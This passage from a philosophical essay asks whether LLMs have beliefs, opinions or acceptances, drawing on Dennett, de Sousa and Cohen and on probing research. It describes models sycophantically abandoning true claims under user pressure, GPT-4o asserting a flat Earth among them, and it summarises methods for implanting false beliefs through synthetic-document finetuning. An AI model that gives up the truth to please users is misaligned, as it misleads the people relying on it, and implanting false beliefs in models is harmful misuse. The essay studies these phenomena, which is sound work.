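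A coherent state marks two sentences that mean the same thing as both true or both false, and marks a sentence and its negation oppositely. Marking "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false would therefore be incoherent. A coherent state also marks a combination such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" as true only if it marks both parts as true. Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the facts. For example, they know that the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so a coherent state must mark exactly one of those options as true. But coherence alone is a weak test, and the probing method that Collin Burns and colleagues built around it turned out to be fragile. Herrmann and Levinstein think this is because many properties other than truth are about as coherent, such as being believed by most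 Westerners.

They use "uniformity" to mean that one way of reading the state should work whatever the subject. The condition would not be met if a probe could sort true from false claims about the sizes of numbers but not about the locations of cities. They admit that this condition is partly for researchers' convenience. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not read them on a subject they hadn't already studied.

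Finally, the model has to use the state as a belief when it generates text. Suppose you tell a model that it is raining and that you can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and it recommends the umbrella. You then shift the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now suggests the newspaper, it was probably using the state. If it still recommends the umbrella however far you shift the activations, the state fails the test, even if a probe can read it perfectly.

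Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that any LLM has a state that meets all four conditions. They mention weak evidence against uniformity from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the truth direction for sentences about cities seemed to differ from the direction for negated sentences about cities.

### One truth direction or several?

Several research teams returned to this problem in 2026. They usually score a probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, a measure called AUROC. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0.

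Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, such probes scored about 0 on negated sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They probably responded to whether the city and the country belonged together, regardless of the "not". By the middle layers, probes trained on the plain sentences worked well on the negated ones too. Researchers who found the earlier failures with negation may therefore have looked too early in the network, so those failures don't show that the models have no coherent representation of truth.

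Even the later directions were reliable mainly for facts that the model could recall. When it had to work something out, such as whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany, probes could read truth only in later layers. Some of this is expected, because a model that hasn't finished counting has no belief yet for a probe to find. The directions also changed when Poulis and colleagues instructed the model to judge whether the statement was correct, which is more troubling for uniformity.

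Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found both general and specialised directions in the same model. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction (such as who carried the One Ring to Mordor) and ethical judgements. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one kind generally worked on the others. But those probes scored only about 0.55 on what the paper calls sycophantic lying, where the model first answered a science question on its own, then switched to a different answer proposed by a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so a general direction exists, but researchers who train on too narrow a set of examples will miss it.

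The model may not have been lying in these cases. A person who hears from a mathematician with a doctorate that the answer is A may change their mind, and if the model did the same, a probe should find that it believes A. The combined probe's success shows that the model's activations differ between answers it switched and answers it kept. That difference could reflect insincerity, but it could also reflect only that the model deferred to someone.

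Ying and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions when it answers questions. They took 1,024 factual questions, paired each right answer with a wrong one of the same type (one person's name with another's, for example), and pushed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along various truth directions. They then measured the change in the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and the wrong answer. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised it by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the right answer by about 5%. The general direction, which was best for detecting truth across subjects, lowered it by 0.07, which makes the odds about 7% worse. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specialised directions, and that only the specialised ones affect what the model writes. But the effects were small and they tested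 only factual questions, so the general direction might still affect the model's output on other tasks.

If models track truth in several ways, it matters whether those ways form a pattern. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares how the directions for different categories of fact lie in relation to one another in fourteen small language models. It finds similar arrangements in all 91 pairs of models, with an average agreement of 0.798 after correction for measurement error. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a state could count as uniform if researchers had a theory of where to look for it on each subject. Such a theory could use a shared arrangement like this one.

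### Planting a false belief

Researchers can also study belief by trying to create one in a model. In 2021, Peter Hase and colleagues asked whether language models have beliefs, and developed methods for detecting, updating and visualising them. Researchers in this period typically changed a single fact and checked whether the model repeated it and drew simple consequences from it. A model could pass such a test by learning a new sentence without changing its view of anything else.

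Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, set a harder test. They gave models 24 false facts of varying plausibility, mostly one at a time and mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. Some concerned events too recent for the model to have read about, and others were possible but false reports of earlier events, such as a golfer turning down a new league. There were also technical errors that sound right (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane) and blatant falsehoods (gravity follows an inverse cube law). They compared three ways of implanting them:

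- prompting, for which another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts per fact and the experimenters kept the best
- mechanistic editing, which changes selected weights to replace one association with another
- synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model further on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the fact for granted, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

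The researchers then measured what they call the depth of the belief. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They tested how widely a model applied this fact by asking for code for a smart oven, or for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They tested how firmly the model held the fact by telling it that it had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. They also had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Finally, they used probes to check whether the model represented the false fact the same way as things it had learned normally.

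| Method | Applied in related tasks | Withstood scrutiny | Ordinary probe classed it as true | Looked like genuine knowledge to a stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Mostly | Often not | Mostly | Rarely |
| Mechanistic editing | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly | Rarely |
| Synthetic documents | Mostly | Mostly, except for blatant falsehoods | Mostly, except for blatant falsehoods | Only for the most plausible facts |

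The prompting results show why no single test is enough. A prompted model wrote code for an oven at 450°F, and ordinary probes usually classed the prompted facts as true, yet the model often abandoned them under pressure. Models trained on synthetic documents generally kept to the facts they had been trained on, and sometimes tried to persuade the model arguing against them. Even when Slocum and colleagues had a reasoning model, Qwen 3 32B, think for longer about whether such a fact was true, it changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

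The researchers also checked whether the trained models might only be pretending. They told a model without that training to pretend that a false fact was true. It kept up the pretence on simple questions but gave the fact up when told to examine its reasoning, while the models trained on documents mostly held to the fact.

For the stricter probe, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts it had already learned. For each fact, they trained a probe on the other 59 to separate true from false, then tested it on that fact. The probe caught most of the false facts but missed all of those about recent events and three of the five about earlier events. The three misses about earlier events are stronger evidence, because the model's original training data contradicted those facts, whereas it had learned nothing that contradicted the recent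 ones and often treated them as plausible from the start.

Even when the probe detected a false fact, the model may still have believed it. The invented documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have responded partly to how normal a statement sounded. A person might likewise remember that a fact had struck her as odd without doubting it. The inconsistency in some models' behaviour is harder to explain away. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the mistake in a passage. On either a deep or a shallow theory of belief, it seems wrong to say without qualification that this model believed the law.

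### Reading confidence from the next word

The tests so far treat belief as all or nothing, but people believe some things more firmly than others. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) propose a way to measure a model's credence, its degree of confidence in a proposition. An LLM assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, not to propositions. A high probability for "Berdychiv" in some sentence means only that the word is likely to come next.

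Their solution is to ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and look at how likely it is to agree. They add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting ("yes", "yeah", "indeed" and so on) to get as(p), and the probabilities of all the ways of dissenting to get ds(p). The model's credence is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose we ask a model whether Balzac was married in Berdychiv. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.50 and other forms of assent 0.10, so as(p) is 0.60. It gives "no" 0.19 and other forms of dissent 0.01, so ds(p) is 0.20. The remaining 0.20 goes to replies that do neither, such as saying that an AI model can't discuss the matter. The credence is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. Using the probability of assent alone would give 0.60, because the evasive replies would count against the belief. For practical purposes, Hofweber and colleagues suggest using only "yes" and "no",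 which gives 0.50/0.69, or about 0.72.

The formula doesn't guarantee that the model's credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. If we asked the same model whether Balzac was *not* married in Berdychiv, its credence might be 0.45, which together with its credence of 0.75 that he was makes 1.20. Hofweber and colleagues use the Brier score to explain what is wrong with this. The score adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth (1 for a true proposition, 0 for a false one), so lower is better. If Balzac did marry there, credences of 0.75 and 0.45 score 0.0625 + 0.2025 = 0.265. If he didn't, they score 0.865. Credences of 0.65 and 0.35, which add up to 1, would score 0.245 and 0.845. They are closer to the truth in both cases, so a system that aims at truth has a reason to prefer them.

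This method needs no probe and works for any proposition you can put as a question. But it measures only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, and they say it will fail for a model that can answer contrary to what it believes. The result could also depend on the wording of the question, as many of a model's answers do. The method therefore doesn't replace the search for an inner state. A probe and the next-word probabilities make each other more credible when they agree. Poulis and colleagues note that earlier researchers sometimes found disagreement between them. In that case, a deep theorist would want to know which better predicts what the model does next.

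### Representation without settled action

Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from the main philosophical theories of representation and argue that LLMs satisfy each of them:

- Their internal states carry information about the world, as the probes show.
- These states affect what the models write, as the changes to Othello-GPT's board show.
- The models reason with them in recognisable ways, for example by combining separately stored facts.
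- The states resemble what they represent in structure. GPT-3 had learned only from text, but after seeing how a few reds matched numerical colour codes, it could work out the codes for blues.
- Training selected them for what they do, much as natural selection favoured the states that help a toad to catch flies.

They concede that some results count against representation, such as the finding that models can complete "A is B" but not "B is A". Still, they consider the case for representation strong.

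Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether LLMs have stable enough dispositions to act, which nearly every theory of belief also requires. Some evidence suggests that they do. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. A version of ChatGPT made more generous offers as the proposer after playing the other role. Coding agents provide better evidence, since they break a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications: users set the agents' goals, each session starts without memories of the last, and training seems to leave models with a patchwork of tendencies that depend on the prompt. The first seems the weakest, because an employee who does what her manager asks still acts on beliefs about how to do it. An agent that keeps notes in files can also partly make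 up for the lack of memory.

The dependence on prompts is more serious, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider two replies. Perhaps each session creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. Or perhaps the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and so sometimes says things it doesn't believe. Probes could test the second reply. If a model tells one user "Paris" and another "Berdychiv" to please them, its internal representation of where Balzac married should be the same in both conversations. If the representation changes with the answer, the first reply looks better.

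They think deep theorists have an easier task than followers of Dennett, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals but relatively little behaviour to study. This advantage is probably shrinking as agents produce more behaviour.

### The world, or what passes for true

Researchers have to train and test their probes on settled claims, since they need to know the right answers. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that, among these claims, being true nearly always goes together with being easy to verify online or being accepted by scientists. A state that tracked one of these other properties instead of truth would be accurate on the test sentences and reasonably coherent. It could also apply to every subject and help the model write plausible text, so it might seem to meet all four conditions.

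Hofweber and colleagues think a state is a belief if it has to meet the standard of being true. If you believe you are the head chef of a French restaurant and you aren't, you have made a mistake, but you can imagine it without making one. A base model's internal states only have to help it predict text. Even if it contained a model of the world, that model could be false and still serve this purpose perfectly. The researchers conclude that base models in general have no beliefs. Further training may change this if it rewards truthful answers, though they admit that human raters can only reward answers that the raters believe are true.

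This argument may also imply that humans have no beliefs. Evolution favoured those of our ancestors who left the most offspring, whether or not their beliefs were true. Yet we have beliefs, presumably because keeping track of the world often helped our ancestors survive. Goldstein and Levinstein argue similarly that an LLM is better at predicting the next word of a physics textbook if it represents some physics. So even a base model might have some states that training preserved because they matched the world, alongside others that only matched the text.

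To tell these apart, researchers need cases where the world and the text disagree. The implanting experiments provide some evidence by varying the text. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their invented documents so that the claims came from well-known institutions, from fictional ones or from nobody in particular, and the source made almost no difference to how well the models learned the claims. The models learned them better when the documents stated the false fact clearly and agreed with one another. A system whose beliefs tracked the world should give more weight to some sources than to others, at least when it has reason to think they are better informed. But people also come to believe what everything they read takes for granted, so this doesn't show that the models have no beliefs.

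A stronger test would use evidence from outside the text. A researcher could take a model that had learned from invented documents that cakes bake at 450°F, connect it to an oven and a camera, and let it burn a few cakes without giving it any text that corrects the temperature. If the model then stopped internally representing 450°F as correct, turned the oven down, and revised its estimate of the bakery's maintenance budget, the state would be responding to the cakes. If it turned the oven down only because the user looked disappointed, and still represented 450°F as correct, the state would more likely be a record of what was in the documents.

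## Opinion in Dennett's sense: betting on a sentence

People also take many things to be true only because they have read them. Almost everyone who thinks that Balzac was married in Berdychiv got it from a sentence, whereas a baker who has burned a few cakes has seen what a hot oven does. Dennett thought these were different kinds of state. The baker has a belief, which a dog that avoids the oven could share, while the others have an opinion.

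### De Sousa's bet

The idea goes back to a 1971 paper by the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, *How to Give a Piece of Your Mind*. Philosophers disagreed about whether belief comes in degrees. Bayesians hold that someone can believe to degree 0.9 that it will rain, and so to degree 0.1 that it won't. On the view de Sousa called classical, you either believe it or you don't. He suggested that Bayesians were describing graded beliefs, which animals, infants and adults all have, while the classical view described assent to a sentence, which adults are also capable of and which doesn't come in degrees.

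Gozzano's *Rationality, Folk Psychology and the Belief-Opinion Distinction* illustrates graded belief with a black box that has a hole in it. Its owner asks you to put your hand in and promises that no scorpion will sting you. You hesitate, because he might mean that there is no scorpion or that there is one that won't sting. Your confidence that the box is safe depends on how far you trust him. But if you then announce that there is no scorpion in the box, you take the all-or-nothing step of adding that sentence to the ones you take to be true.

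De Sousa compared this step to gambling. Dennett (1981) retells the comparison in *Brainstorms*, warning that he is distorting the original. In his version, people collect true sentences and add to the collection by "a bet on truth alone". The bettor's graded beliefs and desires explain the bet, as they would explain a bet on a horse, but the only prize is a true sentence.

A quiz makes the comparison exact. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points, and silence earns nothing. If your credence in your answer is k, then answering gains you on average

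k − (1 − k)c

points. This is above zero only when k is greater than c/(1 + c). If a mistake costs 3 points, you should answer only when your credence is above 0.75. With a credence of 0.8 you would gain 0.2 points on average, and with 0.7 you would lose 0.2. If mistakes cost nothing, any guess is worth making.

Outside a quiz, nobody tells you the value of c. In a bet on truth alone, it stands for how bad you think it is to accept a false sentence, compared with how good it is to accept a true one. Two people with a credence of 0.8 can therefore differ in opinion if one minds mistakes more.

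But assent must take more than a high enough credence. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets and one winner. Your credence that any particular ticket will lose is 0.99, well above 0.75, so you could bet on "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and so on for all 100. Together, those sentences contradict another one you accept, that some ticket will win. In a passage that Olsen (2014) quotes in *Would You Believe That?*, de Sousa says that anyone who thinks his beliefs are inconsistent must suppose that he mishandled his accepted sentences. Yet each of these bets was sound on its own. Someone who wants a consistent collection also has to check each new sentence against the ones already in it.

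### Making up one's mind

Dennett's chapter, "How to Change Your Mind", began as a reply to the philosopher Annette Baier, who thought we could learn what a mind is by looking at changes of mind. Many changes in what we take to be true are not changes of mind. You weren't born knowing that turtles can't fly, and you know it now, but you never made up your mind about it.

Dennett's main example is buying a boat. He tells a broker that he wants a wooden sloop between 32 and 36 feet long, with a diesel engine and several other features, and the broker finds the *Molly B*, which has all of them. Dennett may still decline to buy it without being irrational, perhaps because it turns out to be purple. If he does sign, he has chosen to make a commitment, which is different from having a stronger desire. His desire for the boat may fade the next day, but he has changed his mind only if he backs out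 of the deal.

He thinks making up one's mind about what is true works the same way. We weigh the considerations and at some point we stop, though no rule determines when. Because we can't observe our own credences, we often have to wait and see what we decide. Dennett quotes E. M. Forster: "How can I tell what I think until I see what I say?" The decision is an act, and it begins a state that is more like owning something than like believing something. De Sousa called the act assent but had no name for the state, so Dennett suggested "opinion".

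Dennett compares having a considered opinion to owning a boat, the *Molly B*. He can become less happy with either, but it remains his until he gives it up. On this view, having an opinion is more than having some degree of confidence in it.

In Dennett's sense, only creatures with language have opinions, because only they have sentences, which they have to put in boxes labelled "True" and "False". In Chekhov's *Three Sisters*, Chebutykin reads in his newspaper that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, mutters the sentence twice and says that he must make a note of it. Irina repeats it. Dennett asks whether either of them believed it. The sentence stuck in Dennett's own memory, and whether he would bet on it in a quiz depends on the stakes. If his credence were 0.6, he should answer as long as the penalty for a mistake was less than 1.5 times the reward for a right answer.

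Dennett contrasts this with what he believes about his surroundings at any moment, which he hasn't put into words. For this basic kind of belief he adopts an idea from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, that a belief sorts the ways the world might be into those it leaves open and those it rules out. Two sentences that leave open exactly the same possibilities express the same belief, however different their wording. But someone who thinks that Don Larsen pitched the only perfect game in World Series history has collected a particular sentence as true, and Dennett complains that philosophers keep using such cases as examples of belief.

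Dennett returned to the distinction in *Two Contrasts*. Lecture notes on that paper, *Dennett's Response to Eliminativism*, reduce it to the difference between implicit and explicit belief. In their example, John has always believed that sheep aren't ants, though he has never thought about it. When somebody asks him whether sheep are mammals and he says yes, his belief that they are becomes explicit. This reading leaves out the commitment an opinion requires, since John could put a thought into words just to wonder about it, without yet having an opinion.

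Dennett jokes about Fodor's theory that we think in inner sentences. He says that inferring a store of sentences in the head from the sentences people speak is like supposing that a cold is a collection of sneezes, some of which escape. An opinion involves a sentence, but whatever leads someone to form it may be nothing like a sentence. Likewise, the fact that LLMs produce fluent sentences doesn't show that they store their beliefs as sentences.

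### Acting against one's opinion

Dennett holds that beliefs and desires predict behaviour directly, while opinions predict it only as far as they agree with the underlying beliefs. This is partly true by definition, because we work out what someone believes in the basic sense from what they do, so their behaviour automatically fits their beliefs. Opinions come from a separate act, so they may not fit the person's behaviour.

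This gives Dennett an account of weakness of will and self-deception. Gozzano's examples are a smoker who argues that smoking is dangerous while lighting a cigarette, and a man who buys one lottery ticket and offers it as security for a car. On Dennett's account, the smoker's opinion is that smoking is dangerous, but the beliefs and desires that lead her to light the cigarette don't match it. A dog can't act against its opinions in this way because it doesn't have any.

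Gozzano thinks we don't need to posit this gap in the mind if we loosen our idea of rationality. We know that people often smoke because they are nervous or used to it, so the smoker doesn't baffle us, whatever she says about the risks. That may explain why we excuse her, but it doesn't explain why her actions don't match what she says, which is what Dennett wanted to explain.

Olsen shows another way a sentence can go beyond the belief behind it. Someone who judges the time by the sun has only a rough sense of it, but if you ask her, she will say "twenty to five". She is expected to give a number, so she commits herself to more than she believes. Olsen is still reluctant to call the result an opinion rather than a belief, because people usually can't tell by introspection which of their views came from an act of assent. Dennett could reply that the difference should show in what they do.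 If missing the last bus would be a disaster, the woman who said "twenty to five" will probably leave early.

### Is language the cause or the effect?

Clark (1990), in *Belief, opinion and consciousness*, objects that Dennett attributes too much to language. On Dennett's account, human thought differs from animal thought only because words and sentences let us give our mental contents an artificial precision. Clark thinks Dennett mistakes an effect for a cause. In Clark's view, some feature of the human mind's structure must make conscious language possible, and that feature should also explain other differences between us and animals. Until we know what it is, describing the human mind as an animal mind with sentences added explains very little.

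Venturelli (2005), in *Clark sobre creencias y opiniones*, describes the alternative that Clark developed with Annette Karmiloff-Smith. A mind like ours keeps redescribing what it knows, so that information first used for one task becomes available for others. Clark would count only creatures with this kind of organisation as true believers. That fits the common view that chimpanzees have beliefs and frogs don't. Both animals have beliefs under Dennett's criterion, which also leaves a gap between having beliefs and having opinions.

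Venturelli defends Dennett by arguing that words do more than sharpen existing beliefs. A word is a simple, fixed object that the brain can recognise and combine as it does other objects, and people have used words to build structures of ideas that they couldn't have built otherwise. He also thinks Clark misses the purpose of Dennett's distinction. Dennett wanted to explain what it is to have a belief without first explaining consciousness, so he kept conscious, verbal states separate from beliefs.

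This is a good answer to the charge that opinions are a superficial addition, but a weaker one to Clark's complaint about causes. A dog can learn that "walk" means a walk, but it never builds anything out of such labels, so people must have something else that dogs lack. Dennett can accept that and leave brain science to identify it, but then language is not the only difference between people and dogs.

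LLMs are an awkward case for both sides because they learned from sentences throughout, rather than starting with an animal's mind and adding language to it. The part of Clark's question that still applies is whether information a model learned in one form becomes available to it in others.

### Beliefs about sentences and beliefs about the world

Frankish likens the states of LLMs to opinions partly because both can involve little understanding. For example, he would say "Quarks have half-integer spin" if asked for a fact about quarks, but he could explain it only in the vaguest terms.

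ChatGPT's belief most resembles an opinion in Dennett's sense if it is only about the sentence "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" and not about Balzac. Frankish expects this reading to predict the same replies as the ordinary one, on which the belief is about Balzac. He therefore suspects that the two are "notational variants", like a temperature given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. He adds that the sentence reading may be less economical and that its details could be tricky.

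The details do seem to make a difference. The translation of Chekhov that Dennett quotes spells the town "Berditchev", and ChatGPT wrote "Berdychiv". Someone who had only put Dennett's sentence in the "True" box might not recognise the town in the other spelling, and would have no idea where the bride was that day. ChatGPT placed her correctly. To predict this from beliefs about sentences, we could credit ChatGPT with a separate belief about every relevant sentence in every language, which is hopeless. Or we could credit it with one belief about all the sentences that say or imply that Balzac was married in that town. But that belief picks out the sentences by what they say about Balzac, so it predicts the same text as a belief about the world only because it includes the content of that belief.

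In other cases the narrower reading fits better. Researchers have found models that could complete "A is B" but not "B is A". If a model can name someone's mother but can't name the child when given the mother's name, it seems to have learned a sentence that works in only one direction, since a belief about the family would let it answer both questions. The two readings are equivalent only if we broaden the one about sentences to cover everything that follows from the fact. Otherwise they lead to different predictions, and which reading is right may vary from fact to fact, even within a single model.

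Agents provide another test. When an agent books a train to Berdychiv, the command it sends to the booking site is still a piece of text, but it is a mistake if the train goes somewhere else. If the railway has renamed the station, an agent with a belief about the town would look for the station under its new name, while one that had only collected a sentence would search for the old name and report that the station didn't exist.

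### Where an LLM might make up its mind

An opinion begins with an act, and it isn't obvious when an LLM performs one. Pretraining is a poor candidate, because a model learns things there the way you learned about turtles. The experiments that implanted false beliefs with thousands of invented documents changed what models took to be true, but it would be odd to say the models had changed their minds.

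A better candidate is the moment when the system picks a word. Until then, the network has only a range of probabilities for possible next words. Once it picks "Berdychiv", that word is in the text, however probable it was, and later replies tend to stick to it. Forster's question fits this process fairly well, although models sometimes settle on a word before they reach it, as Claude did with its rhyme.

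Yet most systems pick words partly at random, which is a strange way to bet. Suppose a network gives "Berdychiv" a probability of 0.7 and "Paris" 0.3, and that these figures match how likely each answer is to be right. A person betting on the truth would say "Berdychiv" every time and have a 70% chance of being right. A system that picks words in proportion to their probabilities would say "Paris" in three conversations out of ten, and its chance of being right would be 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. This could be why Frankish got "Paris" on one of his trials. An operator can remove the randomness by having the system always take the likeliest word. The system would then give the same answer to that question in every conversation, but because of the operator's setting rather than any change in the model.

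Dennett kept his view of Balzac's wedding for years. But if an LLM forms an opinion by writing a sentence, the opinion seems to last only as long as the conversation, and sometimes less.

### Giving way under pressure

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested how long models keep to a position when a user pushes them. By core beliefs they mean commitments that people protect, even against arguments they can't answer, because so much else depends on them. They chose five claims: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They regard the claim about Madrid as the least central. They judged the models only by their statements, so the study bears on opinion at least as directly as on belief.

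In each conversation, a user asserted a falsehood, such as that the Earth is flat, and the model rejected it. The user then applied up to 20 kinds of pressure, one per turn. Some were personal, such as suggesting that partners ought to share their beliefs. Others questioned whether a model that had only read about the Earth could know its shape, used the model's earlier concessions against it, or criticised its way of arguing. The user never offered evidence about the claim itself. The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, running each conversation five times.

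Every model gave in on at least one claim. The October models usually did so within three to eight turns. Some agreed that Barcelona was the capital of Spain after accepting that friends should trust each other. GPT-4o said that the Earth was flat and described the sun circling overhead like a lamp in a vast room. By February, several models were resisting the personal appeals, even when the user threatened to end the conversation. General sceptical arguments worked better on them. These models conceded that their confidence only reflected patterns in their training data, applied this to the claim in question, and then withdrew the claim.

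Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement. They did not count a model that expressed some uncertainty but still affirmed that the Earth was round. Dennett would draw the line in the same place, because doubts about an opinion don't retract it, just as doubts about the *Molly B* don't cancel the sale.

Endorsing a falsehood and suspending judgement are very different as bets, however, and the published results don't separate them. Suppose a model's credence that the Earth is round is 0.99. Suspending judgement makes sense if the model would lose more than 99 times as much by being wrong as it would win by being right. Philosophical doubt can make the standard seem that high, and a model could withdraw the claim for that reason without becoming less confident of it. But a higher standard wouldn't lead it to say that the Earth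 is flat. With a credence of 0.01, that bet makes sense only if the model would lose almost nothing by being wrong. If it said so to keep the user's friendship, de Sousa wouldn't count it as assent, because it wasn't a bet on truth alone.

The study also doesn't show how often models give way, because giving way in one run in five was enough to count against a model at any turn. The researchers observe that no model that gave way kept its claim and admitted that it couldn't answer the argument. This adds little, because a model that did so would not have given way. Nor did the researchers put people through the same conversations. A first-year philosophy student may well concede in a seminar that she can't know she has hands, and still act as if she has them.

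A further test would be to change the subject after a model has agreed that the Earth is flat, and ask it for the shortest route from Santiago to Sydney. If the model worked out the route on a globe, its opinion would have changed but not its belief, as with the smoker. If it used a flat map, the pressure would have changed more than its words. GPT-4o's description of the flat world doesn't settle this, because a good storyteller could have written it without believing it.

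### Guessing

Models also answer questions when they don't know the answer. The usual explanation is overconfidence, but a low betting threshold could also explain it. A model with perfectly accurate credences should still guess whenever the penalty for a mistake is small enough.

The table shows what a hypothetical model should do with 100 questions at three different penalties. The model's credence in its best answer is 0.9 for 40 of the questions, 0.6 for another 30 and 0.2 for the last 30, and these credences are accurate. Its guessing rate is the number of questions it answers wrongly divided by the number it either answers wrongly or declines to answer.

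| Cost of a mistake | Credence needed | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0 | 100 | 40 | 100% |
| 1 | above 0.5 | 70 | 16 | 35% |
| 3 | above 0.75 | 40 | 4 | 6% |

The model's knowledge is the same in each row. A high guessing rate could therefore mean that a model overestimates its chance of being right, or that it acts as though mistakes carry little penalty, as it would learn to do if training rewarded right answers and treated wrong ones no worse than silence. To tell these apart, a tester could state the penalty in the prompt and vary it. A model that bets in de Sousa's sense should answer fewer questions as the penalty rises, dropping those it is least likely to get right. If a model still answered every question at a penalty of 9, where betting requires a credence above 0.9, either its confidence would be badly wrong or it wouldn't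 be betting.

Even a model that handled penalties perfectly might have no opinions, though. The quiz tests whether the model answers at the right times. Someone with an opinion also stands by the answer afterwards, and might hold the opinion but decline to answer because the penalty for a mistake is too high.

### Opinion without belief

On Dennett's account, it is perfectly possible to have an opinion about something without believing it. He leaves it open whether Chebutykin believed what he read, and self-deception requires an opinion that one's beliefs don't support. The essay *Belief and Knowledge* goes further. When a juror makes up her mind that the defendant is guilty, its author argues, she often ends up with an intention and not a belief. She has committed herself to thinking and acting from then on as if he were guilty. (This is closer to Frankish's premising policies than to Dennett's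 opinions. As Toribio notes in a review of Frankish, his version covers commitments to think and act, whereas Dennett's covers commitments to assert.)

Dennett says that our beliefs give rise to our judgements and ultimately explain them. To bet on a sentence, a bettor must have some degree of confidence in it and some interest in the prize. A machine that stamped sentences "True" at random would have no opinions, however many sentences it stamped. So anyone who credits an LLM with opinions in Dennett's sense also has to credit it with beliefs, and with at least one desire, either for true sentences or for something they help it to get.

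LLMs can fairly easily have such beliefs by Dennett's predictive standard. Cases where their beliefs and opinions differ are hard to find, since what a chatbot says has to serve as evidence for both. If it says "Berdychiv", we could call that an opinion, or we could say its behaviour fits its belief automatically, as a dog's does.

Opinion and belief can be separated in a few ways. A chatbot might say flatly that Balzac was married in Berdychiv but decline to answer the same question in a quiz where a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, which would suggest a firm opinion resting on a credence below 0.75. Probes might find that a model still represented its original answer as true after a user had talked it into another one. If an agent reports that it has backed up a folder, then makes another copy before deleting anything, it is treating the first backup as less certain than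 it reported.

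## Acceptance in Cohen's sense: taking something as a premise

An agent that reports a finished backup, then copies the folder again before deleting anything, is not relying on its own report. L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished relying on a proposition from feeling sure of it, and thought philosophers had confused matters by focusing mostly on belief. He set out the distinction in a 1989 article and in his book *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992).

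### A feeling and a policy

For Cohen, to believe that p is to be disposed "normally to feel it true that p and false that not-p" when one thinks about the matter. The word "normally" allows for times when the feeling doesn't come. Alston's *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith* gives the examples of a believer who has trouble remembering or needs to concentrate on something else. For Cohen, to accept that p is "to have or adopt a policy of deeming ...". Someone who accepts a proposition uses it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context, whether or not it feels true.

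Mosterín (2002), in *Acceptance Without Belief*, traces the notions of belief and acceptance to an old disagreement. Descartes thought that we judge by an act of will, while Hume thought that beliefs happen to us. Mosterín suggests that they were describing different things. He compares believing to being in love, and accepting to dating or marriage.

A lawyer may believe from the evidence that her client is guilty and still accept that he is innocent while she tries the case. She can decide which premises to argue from, even though she can't make herself feel that he is innocent. Acceptance can also be confined to a context. Soter points out in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* that the lawyer can take her client's innocence for granted in court and stop doing so when she meets friends for brunch, whereas it would be very odd to believe something only on Tuesdays.

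Cohen also holds that belief comes in degrees, from an inkling to certainty, while acceptance is all or nothing. A juror may feel fairly sure that the defendant did it, but her verdict has to be guilty or not guilty. Suppose she hears a confession that the judge then tells the jury to disregard. She can't help being convinced by it, but she can leave it out of the premises for her verdict. Cohen asked whether a verdict should declare what the jurors believe or what they accept. She can obey the judge's instruction only if the verdict should declare what they accept.

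A scientist may accept a hypothesis she knows is unproven while she works out how to test it. Mosterín adds that scientists with limited time and money may prefer one theory to another because it is simpler or makes the calculations easier. These are good reasons to use a theory, but not evidence that it is true.

### What follows from a premise

In Cohen's view, anyone who accepts some premises, and sees that a conclusion follows from them, must either accept the conclusion or give up a premise. Logicians call this requirement closure under deduction. If the lawyer accepts that her client was in Leeds all evening, and that nobody in Leeds could have fired the shot, she has to accept that he didn't fire it. Feeling sure carries no such requirement, so someone may feel sure of some axioms but feel nothing about a distant theorem.

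Closure matters most when there are many premises. Take 100 independent claims and suppose that you have a credence of 0.99 in each. The probability that all of them are true is

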